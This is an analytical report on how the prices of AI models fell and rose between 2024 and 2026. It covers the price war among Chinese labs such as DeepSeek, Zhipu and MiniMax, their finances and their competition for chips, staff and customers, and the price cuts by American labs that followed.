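V4-Flash costs a third as much per token, but in this example it costs 25% more per completed task. On an easy task that both models solve with the same number of tokens, V4-Flash would cost a third as much. Kimi K3's output price was nearly four times V4-Pro's peak price, but K3 would still be cheaper for a task it could finish with a fifth of the tokens.

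Caching makes bills even harder to compare. In a long conversation, most of the input is earlier text eligible for the low cached price. Wang writes that some providers reuse 90% of the input but bill the customer as if they had reused only 10%. At V4-Pro's peak prices, a million input tokens cost $0.17 if 90% are cached and $1.19 if 10% are. A provider that bills this way can therefore charge seven times as much as DeepSeek while advertising the same list price.

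*The Price of Intelligence: A Quality-Adjusted Price Index for AI Services* (Zhu, 2026), which is unrelated to Zhou's article of the same name, measures how much these effects change the overall price trend. It uses 21,024 prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. Prices fell by about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026 when each model's own price is tracked from month to month, the method statistical agencies use for software. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, they fell by about 52% a year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

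The quality adjustment is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks (standard tests). When Zhu left out those whose questions had probably leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated rate of price decline changed by two thirds.

### How much of the fall was due to Chinese rivalry?

Rivalry clearly caused some of the price cuts of May 2024, which came too close together for falling costs to explain them.

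But prices were also falling fast elsewhere. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on six benchmarks. The price fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. Alibaba's price cut for Qwen-Long, the largest cut of May 2024, was also 40-fold. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest prices would have fallen a long way within a year or so even without a Chinese price war.

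OpenAI's prices support this. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in 2023, and GPT-4o cost $5 in May 2024. In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o mini at 15 cents, one cent more than DeepSeek-V2. OpenAI did not sell its models in mainland China, and it competed with Google and Anthropic at home.

The decline continued after 2024. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), also from Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, or about 47% a quarter. The estimate is based on the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date and includes the cost of all the tokens it uses. The leading example involves only OpenAI models, not Chinese ones. In early 2025, o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04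 cents.

This estimate is compatible with Zhu's finding that the cost of a completed task stopped falling. Roodman and Bye hold the score fixed and assume the buyer always switches to the cheapest model, but many buyers move to the newest model and give it harder work. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found both trends in the same data. The price of a fixed level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold.

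Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of falling prices, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. They reasoned that anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should already keep its price close to cost. If closed models' prices fall faster than open ones', the difference should come from shrinking profit margins. They then divided the open-weight trend by the fall in hardware prices to estimate the contribution of better algorithms. This was about 3-fold a year, more than that of either hardware or competition.

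The method depends on open-weight models selling near cost, but two Chinese labs that publish their weights have not always priced them that way. DeepSeek earned a large margin in 2026, and Zhipu sold below cost for a time. A change in either company's margin would appear in this calculation as technical progress or the lack of it.

The 10% annual fall in Zhu's figures counts only changes in the prices of existing models. It accounts for about 13% of the quality-adjusted decline, and new models account for the rest. So cuts to existing models, like most of those in May 2024 and June 2026, were a small part of the worldwide fall. But companies also set launch prices with their rivals in mind, as ByteDance did with Doubao Pro, so competition could account for much more than 13% of the decline.

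The price increases of 2026 also point to causes beyond China. Prices in China and abroad both fell in 2024 and both rose in 2026, according to CAICT. They should have moved differently if domestic rivalry had been the main force behind Chinese prices. Larger models and growing demand for computing power affected labs everywhere. Domestic rivalry better explains the timing of particular cuts, especially when several companies acted within days of one another.

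It is impossible to say precisely how much of the price decline came from rivalry and how much from technology, partly because each influenced the other. Pressure to charge less gives a lab a reason to look for cheaper methods, and DeepSeek's latent attention made it hard for rivals to keep their old prices. Foreign prices don't provide an independent comparison, because hosting companies around the world could use DeepSeek's open weights, so Chinese competition may have lowered the prices that American labs could charge. Separating the effect of thinner margins from that of cheaper technology would require knowing what each model cost to run before and after each price change, and the large Chinese companies have not published those costs.

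## Which labs had the money, chips and staff to stay in?

Of the six start-ups known as tigers, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot were still among China's leading labs in 2026. Baichuan and 01.AI gave up training large general-purpose models in early 2025. Training cost these companies several times what they earned, and after January 2025 they could use DeepSeek's best model for free. These were probably bigger reasons than the price war.

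### What became of the six start-ups

| Start-up | Still training large base models? | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | yes | listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 |
| MiniMax | yes | listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 |
| Moonshot | yes | stopped paying for user growth, then raised its prices |
| StepFun | yes, at least until it released Step-3 in July 2025 | |
| Baichuan | no, since early 2025 | moved into healthcare |
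| 01.AI | no, since early 2025 | builds business tools on DeepSeek's models |

Baichuan and 01.AI changed course after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to Lau in *Zhipu shifts IPO strategy amid management turmoil, stiff competition*. Because of R1, Zhipu also lost many clients to DeepSeek and found it harder to win new corporate orders. Within about six months, Zhipu's chief strategy officer, chief operating officer and two vice presidents resigned, and its fundraising slowed for a time.

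Zhipu had planned to list on a mainland Chinese exchange but chose Hong Kong after running into obstacles, according to Caixin's *Cash Hungry China AI Companies Turn to Hong Kong Listings* (2025). CGTN (2026) calls Zhipu the first Chinese AI software maker to go public. Its shares began trading on 8 January 2026, and by mid-afternoon the company was worth about HK$57.7 billion (Zhou, *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong*).

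MiniMax's share sale the same month was even more popular, with about 420,000 retail investors ordering more than 1,800 times the shares available to them (Caixin's *MiniMax’s Hong Kong IPO Oversubscribed 1,848 Times as AI Frenzy Builds* (2026)). Less than six months later, MiniMax was seeking a second listing on the mainland. Taibo attributes this to the company's need for more money and to mainland investors paying higher prices, often 30% to 40% above those in Hong Kong.

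The revenue Moonshot gained from Kimi K3's much higher price is harder to estimate. Huxiu reported that the company's valuation rose sevenfold in half a year, but that reflects investors' expectations rather than sales. Zhipu is a better-documented case of a lab raising its prices.

### What Zhipu and MiniMax earned and spent

Zhipu and MiniMax had to disclose their finances to list their shares. In the table, Zhipu's figures are in millions of yuan and MiniMax's are in millions of dollars.

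| Company and period | Revenue | Research and development | Research as a multiple of revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 2023 | 124.5 | 528.9 | 4.2 | 788.0 |
| Zhipu, 2024 | 312.4 | 2,195.4 | 7.0 | 2,958.0 |
| Zhipu, 2025 | 724.3 | 3,180.4 | 4.4 | 4,718.2 |
| Zhipu, first half of 2026 | 953.9 | about 2,100 | 2.2 | about 2,000 |
| MiniMax, 2023 | 3.5 | 70.0 | 20.2 | 269.2 |
| MiniMax, 2024 | 30.5 | 189.0 | 6.2 | 465.2 |
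| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 53.4 | 180.3 | 3.4 | 512.0 |

The net losses overstate how fast the companies were using up cash, because they include accounting items such as changes in the value of investors' special rights. Without such items, Zhipu lost 3.18 billion yuan in 2025, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. MiniMax's adjusted loss for the first nine months of that year was $186 million, just over a third of its reported loss, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*.

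Lau cites a report in the Chinese magazine Caijing that overestimated Zhipu's 2024 revenue almost tenfold, at about 3 billion yuan.

Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax depended heavily on selling tokens through an API, where the price war took place. In the first half of 2025, 85% of Zhipu's revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers, a business with a gross margin of 59%. MiniMax got 71% of its revenue from consumer products, mainly a video generator and an app for chatting with virtual characters.

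Zhipu reported in August that API and other online services brought in 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 26.3% in 2025. Revenue from these services rose to about 825 million yuan from 29 million a year earlier, while revenue from installed models fell by about a fifth. Zhipu had raised its API prices by 83% in early 2026, but that explains only a small part of the 28-fold increase. Most of it must have come from heavier use, especially by programmers.

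Zhipu still spent more than twice its revenue on research. Mo and Baptista of Reuters report that its net loss narrowed only from 2.4 billion yuan to 2 billion.

### The risks they described to investors

MiniMax warned investors that many of its competitors had more money, technology and data, and could outspend it on training, computing equipment, staff and marketing. It said stiffer competition could make it harder to stand out and keep its "pricing power".

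Zhipu likewise said the technology giants can promote a model to the huge numbers of people who already use their other products. But it thought businesses might not want to buy AI from a giant that competes with them, or might worry about appearing to fall under its influence. The other risks Zhipu listed included losing researchers and senior managers, and depending on outside suppliers of computing power, whose prices could change.

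No company dominated the Chinese market. Zhipu ranked second in 2024 with 6.6% of what businesses and public bodies spent on large models, according to Frost & Sullivan, the consultancy Zhipu hired for its stock market listing. The leader had 9.4%, and the top five together had a third. Zhipu did not name the other four, but their founding dates and stock exchanges match those of iFlytek, Alibaba, SenseTime and Baidu.

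### DeepSeek's first outside money

In a July 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's founder, Liang, said the company had no plans to raise money in the short term. He said money had never been its problem, but bans on shipments of advanced chips were.

Less than two years later, DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, in its first outside funding round. Momentum Works reports that DeepSeek completed the round in May 2026 and that Liang put in 20 billion yuan, or 40%. "Completed" probably means that investors had committed the money, since The Information described the round as still being finalised in September.

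DeepSeek needed so much money because of its spending on equipment. It spent roughly 11 billion yuan on buying and renting computing equipment in the first seven months of 2026, which was 23 times its revenue for the same period. At that rate, 50 billion yuan would cover about 32 months of equipment spending.

Zhipu had 8.9 billion yuan available in October 2025, including unused bank credit. That was enough for about 27 months at its rate of spending, but would have covered less than six months of DeepSeek's equipment purchases and rentals. A lab could apparently stay in the market while spending much less than DeepSeek. It is less clear whether such a lab could also keep up with DeepSeek's models, and Zhipu's research spending was still rising by more than a third a year in 2026.

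The largest companies could pay for models with income from their other businesses. Liang did not think this guaranteed that they would win. He said in 2024 that if more money meant more innovation, the big companies would already have monopolised innovation.

### Competing for chips and data centres

Money didn't guarantee a lab the chips it wanted. DeepSeek had an early advantage because its backer, High-Flyer, owned 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In 2024 it was the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with such a stock, according to the introduction to Liang's interview. ChinaTalk also quotes the analyst Dylan Patel's guess that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 newer Nvidia chips, though DeepSeek had acknowledged only the A100s.

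The US government limited how many good chips reached China, but the companies competing for them there were mostly Chinese. An American lab had no reason to bid for an H800, the export version of Nvidia's H100, or for chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers.

On 16 January 2025 the US government put Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, which bars listed companies from buying many American products without a licence. Zhipu told investors that this did no serious harm because it had not relied on any product that the rules covered. Zhipu trains large models, but it probably rented most of its computing power from companies that owned the chips. Its 2025 accounts fit this explanation, since spending on equipment and other long-term assets fell by 84%, to 75 million yuan, while research spending rose by 45%.

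MiniMax also depended on rented machines. Its main suppliers were cloud companies, and in the first nine months of 2025 it paid the largest one $54.9 million, slightly more than its revenue for the period. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Huawei all rent out computing power in China and also train models, so a start-up may well be renting from a rival that could use the same chips.

Zhipu reported that demand for computing power had exceeded supply since February 2026. It raised its prices and adapted its GLM-5 model to run on Chinese chips. It told shareholders that the model ran about as efficiently on these chips as on the best foreign ones, but gave no measurements to support this.

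Zhipu was also exploring deals in which foreign data centres would supply computing power for a share of revenue. A Chinese lab is likely to compete with American ones for that computing power, but not for H800s or Huawei chips.

### Competing for researchers

MiniMax disclosed that its core research team included people who had worked at Microsoft, Google, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. It didn't say how many came from each company, or when.

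Fuli Luo, the head of Xiaomi's language model team, is a clearer example of a move between Chinese labs. Before Xiaomi hired her, she helped build DeepSeek-V2, the model that started the price war, and co-wrote its 2024 paper.

Zhipu tried to keep its staff with contracts that restricted them from joining competitors. It also gave them more shares, and the cost of its share-based pay rose from 4 million yuan in the first half of 2024 to 159 million in the first half of 2025. Competition for staff is one possible reason for the increase, but companies also often hand out shares before going public.

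DeepSeek relied less on experienced hires. Liang said in 2024 that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas. Most of the staff were new graduates, doctoral students close to finishing, or people a few years out of university.

In 2026 he told investors that the shortage of AI talent was temporary and had already eased greatly. He said companies had once been short of people who could build websites too, and that training more of them had taken only two or three years. His argument is reasonable for the total number of trained people, but it doesn't address Zhipu's worry, which was losing one of the few researchers who had already built a leading model.

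### Did the price war drive companies out?

Zhipu's accounts provide the best evidence that the price war did some damage. Its gross margin on cloud services, the part of the business that includes API sales, was 31% in 2023 and 3.4% in 2024. The annual figure hides a sharper fall. In the first half of 2024, Zhipu made a gross profit of 5.18 million yuan on cloud revenue of 18.10 million. For the whole year it made only 1.63 million on 48.48 million. The margin for the second half was therefore

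(1.63 − 5.18) ÷ (48.48 − 18.10) = −3.55 ÷ 30.38 = −11.7%.

Zhipu was selling cloud access below cost in the months after the price war began, half a year before its published margin turned negative.

But the amounts were small compared with what Zhipu spent on research. If it had charged five times as much for all its cloud services in 2024, the increase needed to undo the price cut on its entry-level model, and kept every customer, it would have earned another 194 million yuan. That is 9% of its research spending that year and less than 7% of its net loss. Zhipu would still have needed investors to cover nearly all the rest.

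Zhipu may not be typical, since it earned most of its money from installed models. A start-up that relied entirely on API sales would have lost a larger share of its revenue, but it would probably have spent much more on research than it earned at either price.

The pattern of exits doesn't suggest that the price war drove companies out either. Zhipu, which joined the cuts of May 2024, and Moonshot, which held its ordinary API prices that month, both stayed in the market, while 01.AI refused to cut and left. Companies that refused to cut still faced cheaper competitors, but if low prices had been decisive, some companies should have left in the second half of 2024. Baichuan and 01.AI instead changed course in early 2025, directly after R1's release.

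R1 posed a different threat to them because DeepSeek published the model's weights. A company that wanted to sell healthcare software or business tools no longer had to train its own base model, and could build on one better than any it was likely to produce. Lau also notes that R1 led investors to question whether to keep putting huge sums into base models, and a company with large losses couldn't continue without that money.

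The cost of training would probably have forced some start-ups out even without DeepSeek. Zhipu's annual research spending grew from 84 million yuan in 2022 to 3.2 billion in 2025. Few companies could have found that much money, whatever they charged for tokens. DeepSeek most likely made the exits happen sooner. The price war may have contributed by making investors less hopeful about future profits, but the rush for MiniMax's shares suggests many weren't put off for long.

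### Liang's forecasts and the new entrants

In 2024, Liang predicted that two or three of the six other start-ups might survive and that some of the rest would turn into something quite different. He was nearly right. Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot remained major labs, StepFun may count as a fourth survivor, and Baichuan and 01.AI changed their business.

His 2026 forecast has been less accurate so far. He told investors that China had far too many companies building base models, compared with perhaps three in the United States, and that "three or four" real competitors would eventually remain. But at least eight Chinese labs took part in that year's price changes: DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi.

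New companies were also still arriving. According to Osawa's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, three big technology companies had begun developing large models from scratch: the games developer miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the food delivery company Meituan. Osawa compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash doing so in the United States.

Liang gave no date, so the forecast could still come true. He also had a reason to make it, since investors would pay more for one of the last three or four labs than for one of a dozen.

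His explanation of how the field would shrink seems weaker than his forecast that it would. He thought companies were building models because they expected high profits, and would stop when they found little money in it. This may be true of start-ups that depend on their models for income. But Xiaomi can use a model in its phones and Meituan can use one in its delivery app, so either might keep training models even if it never made a profit selling tokens. If the market shrinks to three or four labs, Zhipu and MiniMax may be in more danger than some of the companies that entered after them.

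## Whose customers are Chinese labs competing for?

Chinese labs compete almost entirely with one another for businesses and consumers in China, because the leading American labs don't sell there. They compete with OpenAI and Anthropic mainly for developers abroad. By late 2026, Chinese models processed far more tokens than American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers one API for many labs' models. But OpenRouter customers still spent more on American models for most kinds of work.

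### Chinese businesses

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, but for a long time it did little to keep Chinese developers off its API. *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups* describes its enforcement as light, citing the Chinese newspaper Securities Times. In late June 2024, OpenAI emailed developers in unsupported regions that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. China was not among the 188 places on OpenAI's supported list, according to Dou (2024) in *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* confirms that the block took effect on schedule.

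Zhipu was the first Chinese lab to react, according to the South China Morning Post (2024), and nearly ten others soon followed. Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China* describes many of the offers, which came out on 25 June. Global Times also describes offers from Tencent and SenseTime.

| Company | Offer |
|---|---|
| Zhipu | 50 million tokens of GLM-4 and 100 million of the cheaper GLM-4-Air; large customers could get as many tokens as they had used at OpenAI |
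| Baidu | 50 million tokens of Ernie 3.5, plus as many as the customer had used at OpenAI |
| Alibaba | 22 million tokens and help with the move |
| Tencent | 100 million tokens for new users until the end of July |
| SenseTime | 50 million tokens and help with the move |
| 01.AI | 100 yuan of credit, plus 50% extra on every payment |
| MiniMax | free use of its abab 6.5s model |

TechNode's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (2024) described Zhipu's offer as the most generous. Its GLM-4 tokens alone were worth 5,000 yuan at list price, compared with 25 yuan for the free allowance Zhipu had advertised in May. Baidu's 50 million tokens were worth about 600 yuan. 01.AI, which had refused to cut prices in May, called its offer "half-price", but it gave customers 150 yuan of credit for 100 yuan, a discount of a third.

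The number of customers at stake was probably small. Pandaily thought OpenAI's block would have limited impact, because a company needed official approval to offer a model to the Chinese public and many firms that relied on OpenAI's models ran their products on overseas sites. Businesses in China could also buy the same models through the Azure cloud of OpenAI's partner Microsoft. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* reports that Microsoft published a guide for moving to an equivalent service from its Chinese partner, 21Vianet.

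OpenAI's withdrawal removed an alternative for developers who cared more about quality than price, but it can't have caused the price war, which had begun seven weeks earlier. Zhou Hongyi, the chairman of the security software company 360, said the withdrawal would speed up the growth of Chinese models. 360 sold one of those models, and its shares rose 6.9% that day.

Anthropic didn't sell in China, but until September 2025 Chinese companies could still buy access through subsidiaries in other countries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China, wherever it operates. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, for example, can no longer be a customer. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data and help the intelligence services.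 It also feared that these companies would use Claude's answers to train competing models, a technique called distillation.

Anthropic's rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among other companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. All three train their own models, so Anthropic was turning away customers that were also its rivals.

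Some individuals still get around these restrictions. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) describes a video maker in Chengdu who reaches Claude through a VPN, which hides the user's location, and pays through an intermediary. When Anthropic blocked the latest account, the video maker switched to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. A bank or a manufacturer could hardly build its software on a service it might lose without warning, though a freelancer may accept that risk.

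American open-weight models were harder to keep out, since a Chinese company could download Meta's Llama and run it on its own machines. Meta therefore competed for business users in China in 2023 and early 2024, even though it earned nothing from them. Llama has since lost much of its appeal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models have overtaken it in popularity worldwide.

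Chinese labs therefore compete for business customers at home mainly with each other. This was already largely true in May 2024, and the remaining American competition has since shrunk. The bigger change is in which Chinese rivals the labs fear. In 2024, start-ups worried about the internet giants' low prices, but in 2025 DeepSeek took many of Zhipu's clients.

### Chinese consumers

ByteDance's Doubao is by far the most popular chatbot in China. The app analytics firm QuestMobile put it at 382 million monthly users in its ranking for the first half of 2026, as 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) reports. By September it had 419 million, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026).

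Some people open an app daily and others only once a month, so the number of users doesn't fully measure how much an app is used. The table combines QuestMobile's ranking with its September figures on how often people use each app, which come from 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026).

| App | Company | Monthly users, first half of 2026 | Uses per person in September 2026 |
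|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 382 million | 72.0 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 167 million | under 20 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 130 million | 65.9 |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | under 130 million | 38.7 |

People use DeepSeek much more than Qwen, even though Qwen has more users. If both had about as many users in September as in the first half of the year, people used DeepSeek about 8.6 billion times that month and Qwen at most 3.3 billion times. Doubao's total was about 30 billion. The average DeepSeek user spent 136.7 minutes a month in the app, slightly more than the 132.5 minutes for Doubao. Between June and September, time per person rose 9.5% for DeepSeek and fell 7.8% for Doubao, perhaps because Doubao was adding many occasional users.

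DeepSeek also supplies one of these competitors. Tencent was able to build DeepSeek's model into Yuanbao because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Yuanbao's daily users then increased tenfold, according to an article digest attached to Caixin Global's *China's AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026). Yuanbao had nearly 33 million monthly users by September 2025. A company with a good way to reach consumers can compete for them without having the best model.

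### The Lunar New Year giveaways

The most expensive round of this contest came at the Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February 2026. Chinese families traditionally give cash in red envelopes at the holiday, and internet companies have long handed out digital ones to promote new products. According to Pekingnology's *China's Spring Festival AI War* (2026), an earlier "red envelope war" got people to set up mobile payments, which they needed to collect the money. In 2026, the companies used the same method to get people to try their chatbots.

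Baidu promised 500 million yuan in giveaways to boost AI adoption, and Tencent promised 1 billion. On 2 February, Alibaba announced a 3 billion yuan giveaway that would begin four days later, according to Malay Mail's *Chinese tech giants splash billions on red‑envelope giveaways to boost AI adoption* (2026). The three pledges total 4.5 billion yuan, or about $650 million. Alibaba's pledge alone was nearly as much as Zhipu spent on research in all of 2025.

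That total excludes ByteDance's budget and counts promised sums rather than audited spending. The Information reports that ByteDance raffled 100,000 prizes, including humanoid robots, drones and electric cars, and gave away cash prizes of up to 8,888 yuan ($1,288). Part of Alibaba's money went on 25-yuan shopping vouchers that people could spend on Alibaba's own services, so some of the cost presumably came back as sales.

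The companies spent so much because they hoped people would start their shopping in a chatbot. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Michigan Public (2026) that Alibaba wants Qwen to be "the new everything app". A person could order food, book a flight and make a doctor's appointment in one conversation. Alibaba has the shops and payment system for this, while Tencent can reach people through WeChat and ByteDance through Douyin. Each could lose business worth far more than API sales if its customers begin shopping through a competitor's chatbot.

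Alibaba's campaign worked at first. Qwen had 73.5 million users on 7 February, the day after the campaign began, slightly fewer than Doubao's 78.7 million, according to an AI-generated timeline attached to Caixin Global's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026). Cinema ticket bookings through Qwen rose 372-fold over the holiday, though presumably from a very low base. Baidu said its assistant's monthly users had quadrupled. The campaigns also drew the attention of China's market regulator, which summoned seven platforms on 14 February for talks about fair competition.

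The campaign had a weaker effect on habits. By September the average Qwen user opened the app less than once a day, about a quarter as often as the average Doubao user. People who use Qwen mainly to shop may have no reason to open it every day, so the low figure doesn't mean the campaign failed. But Doubao's lead widened again, despite Alibaba's larger announced budget.

QuestMobile concluded in November that the contest to be the app people open first was nearly over, and that companies were now competing on how often people use their apps. Competition has also spread to office software. AI office tools had 193 million monthly users in China in October 2026, 84% more than in July, according to 界面's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026). Alibaba led with 46.7 million users, followed by Tencent's WorkBuddy with 36.7 million and ByteDance's office version of Doubao with 19.3 million.

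In May 2024 ByteDance's main competitor for chatbot users was Baidu, whose Ernie Bot it had just overtaken on Apple devices. By late 2026 Baidu had fallen far behind, and ByteDance's main competitors were Alibaba in number of users and DeepSeek in frequency of use. No American company has ever been a significant competitor.

### Developers abroad

Developers in Berlin or San Francisco can use DeepSeek, Claude or GPT with equal ease, so Chinese and American labs compete directly for them. OpenRouter is the usual source for comparisons because it publishes weekly token counts for the models it offers.

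In the week to 22 November 2026, OpenRouter's customers used 210 trillion tokens. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The other three, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, processed 19 trillion, or 9%. Chinese models had led for 30 weeks in a row, since about the end of April 2026. American models were still ahead at the end of 2025, according to the economist Peter Berezin, whose analysis appears in 观察者网's *中国AI模型token使用量反超美国同行* (2026).

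The 53% and 9% shares cover only the nine most-used models, and the remaining 38% of tokens went to models whose nationality the reports don't give. Two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 80.5 trillion tokens, almost three quarters of the Chinese total. The next most-used Chinese models, from Zhipu and Tencent, processed 12.2 trillion and 10.2 trillion. Without DeepSeek, the Chinese lead over the American models would shrink from almost six to one to about 1.6 to one.

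OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Its customers use about 30 trillion tokens a day, while people and companies in China were using about 500 trillion a day in June. It appeals to developers who like to compare models and switch between them, and who are probably more sensitive to price than most customers. A large American company is more likely to buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or through its usual cloud provider. OpenRouter's figures don't include any of that use.

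Counting tokens also favours cheap models. At list prices, a dollar buys about 1.5 million output tokens from DeepSeek's V4-Flash off-peak, but only 50,000 from Claude Opus 5.5. If customers spent the same amount on each, V4-Flash would account for 97% of the tokens.

OpenRouter's spending figures show American labs in a much stronger position. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that writing software to a given plan is the largest category of spending on the platform, and that Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. Liu reports that Chinese models led spending in only seven of nearly 30 categories in August.

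Downloads show how widely developers use Chinese models outside paid APIs. Brookings reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open weights, and that developers there now publish more adaptations of Chinese models than of American ones. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, which he called "fast and cheap".

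When someone downloads a Chinese lab's model, an American lab can lose a customer without the Chinese lab earning any money. Liu interviewed an entrepreneur in Los Angeles who runs Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on a local server and finds it as good as Claude for about 70% of everyday work.

Price is the main attraction for customers who do pay. *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) reports an estimate by the bank UBS that API access to Chinese models often costs 10% to 20% as much as access to foreign ones. UBS also thinks Chinese providers can earn gross margins of 20% to 40% at those prices, so they needn't be selling at a loss to win foreign customers.

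### Did Chinese competition force American labs to cut prices?

American prices fell sharply in the second half of 2026. The table gives the main changes in dollars per million tokens, with input first and output second.

| Date | Model | Earlier price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 / 6 | 0.20 / 1.20 |
| 30 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.50 / 15 | 2 / 12 |
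| 22 September | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | new model | 4 / 20 |
| 22 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol | new model | 2 / 10 |
| 22 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna | new model | 0.10 / 0.50 |
| 7 October | Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 1 / 5 (Haiku 4.5) | 0.10 / 0.50 |

OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and Terra by 20% about three weeks after launching them. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. According to Liu, Anthropic had also dropped a plan to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5.

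The 90% price cut for Haiku reported in Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* overstates what customers save. The new model can split the same text into about 30% more tokens, according to 机器之心's *价格暴降90%，多项测试超GPT-6 Luna！Anthropic最便宜模型来了*, so a customer with short prompts may save closer to 87%. For longer prompts, the price per token fell by only half. Anthropic estimates that a typical customer's costs fall by about 75%.

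Liu's headline credits these price cuts to China. 董's *同日推出"廉价模型"，OpenAI和Anthropic开打"价格战* does too, calling Chinese open-weight models the driving force behind the September releases. A Financial Times report on the same releases, as summarised in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic和OpenAI同日发布低价AI模型，价格战加剧* (2026), was more cautious. It described open-weight models, mostly Chinese, as a threat to both labs, and cited figures from the cloud company Vercel showing that these models were taking market share. But it also mentioned that Anthropic wanted more customers before listing its shares and that OpenAI was trying to recover from a slow start to the year.

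OpenAI attributed its lower prices to efficiency. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company said its models had helped rewrite the software they run on, which lowered the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20% and made generating tokens more than 15% more efficient. The announcement doesn't mention China, but a company would be unlikely to say publicly that a competitor had forced it to charge less.

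These savings are too small to explain the largest cut. Together they lower costs by at most about 30%, while the price of Luna fell by 80%. OpenAI mentioned other improvements without giving numbers, so the total saving may have been larger. But it left the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, its most powerful model at the time, unchanged. Lower running costs alone would not normally produce cuts of 80%, 20% and nothing within one family of models. OpenAI probably launched Luna with a high profit margin and gave up much of it where competition was strongest.

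Chinese labs were an important part of that competition. Customers can replace small, cheap models with open-weight ones most easily, and DeepSeek was selling V4-Flash at 14 cents for input and 28 cents for output when OpenAI cut Luna's price. Anthropic's and OpenAI's most expensive models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, stayed at $10 for input and $50 for output in September. One would expect this pattern if Chinese models put the most pressure on the cheap end of the market.

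Customers were also complaining about their bills. An AI consultant said that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Part of this pressure would exist without Chinese competition, because newer models use more tokens per task. But customers can threaten to leave more convincingly when they have a cheaper alternative, which in 2026 was often a Chinese model.

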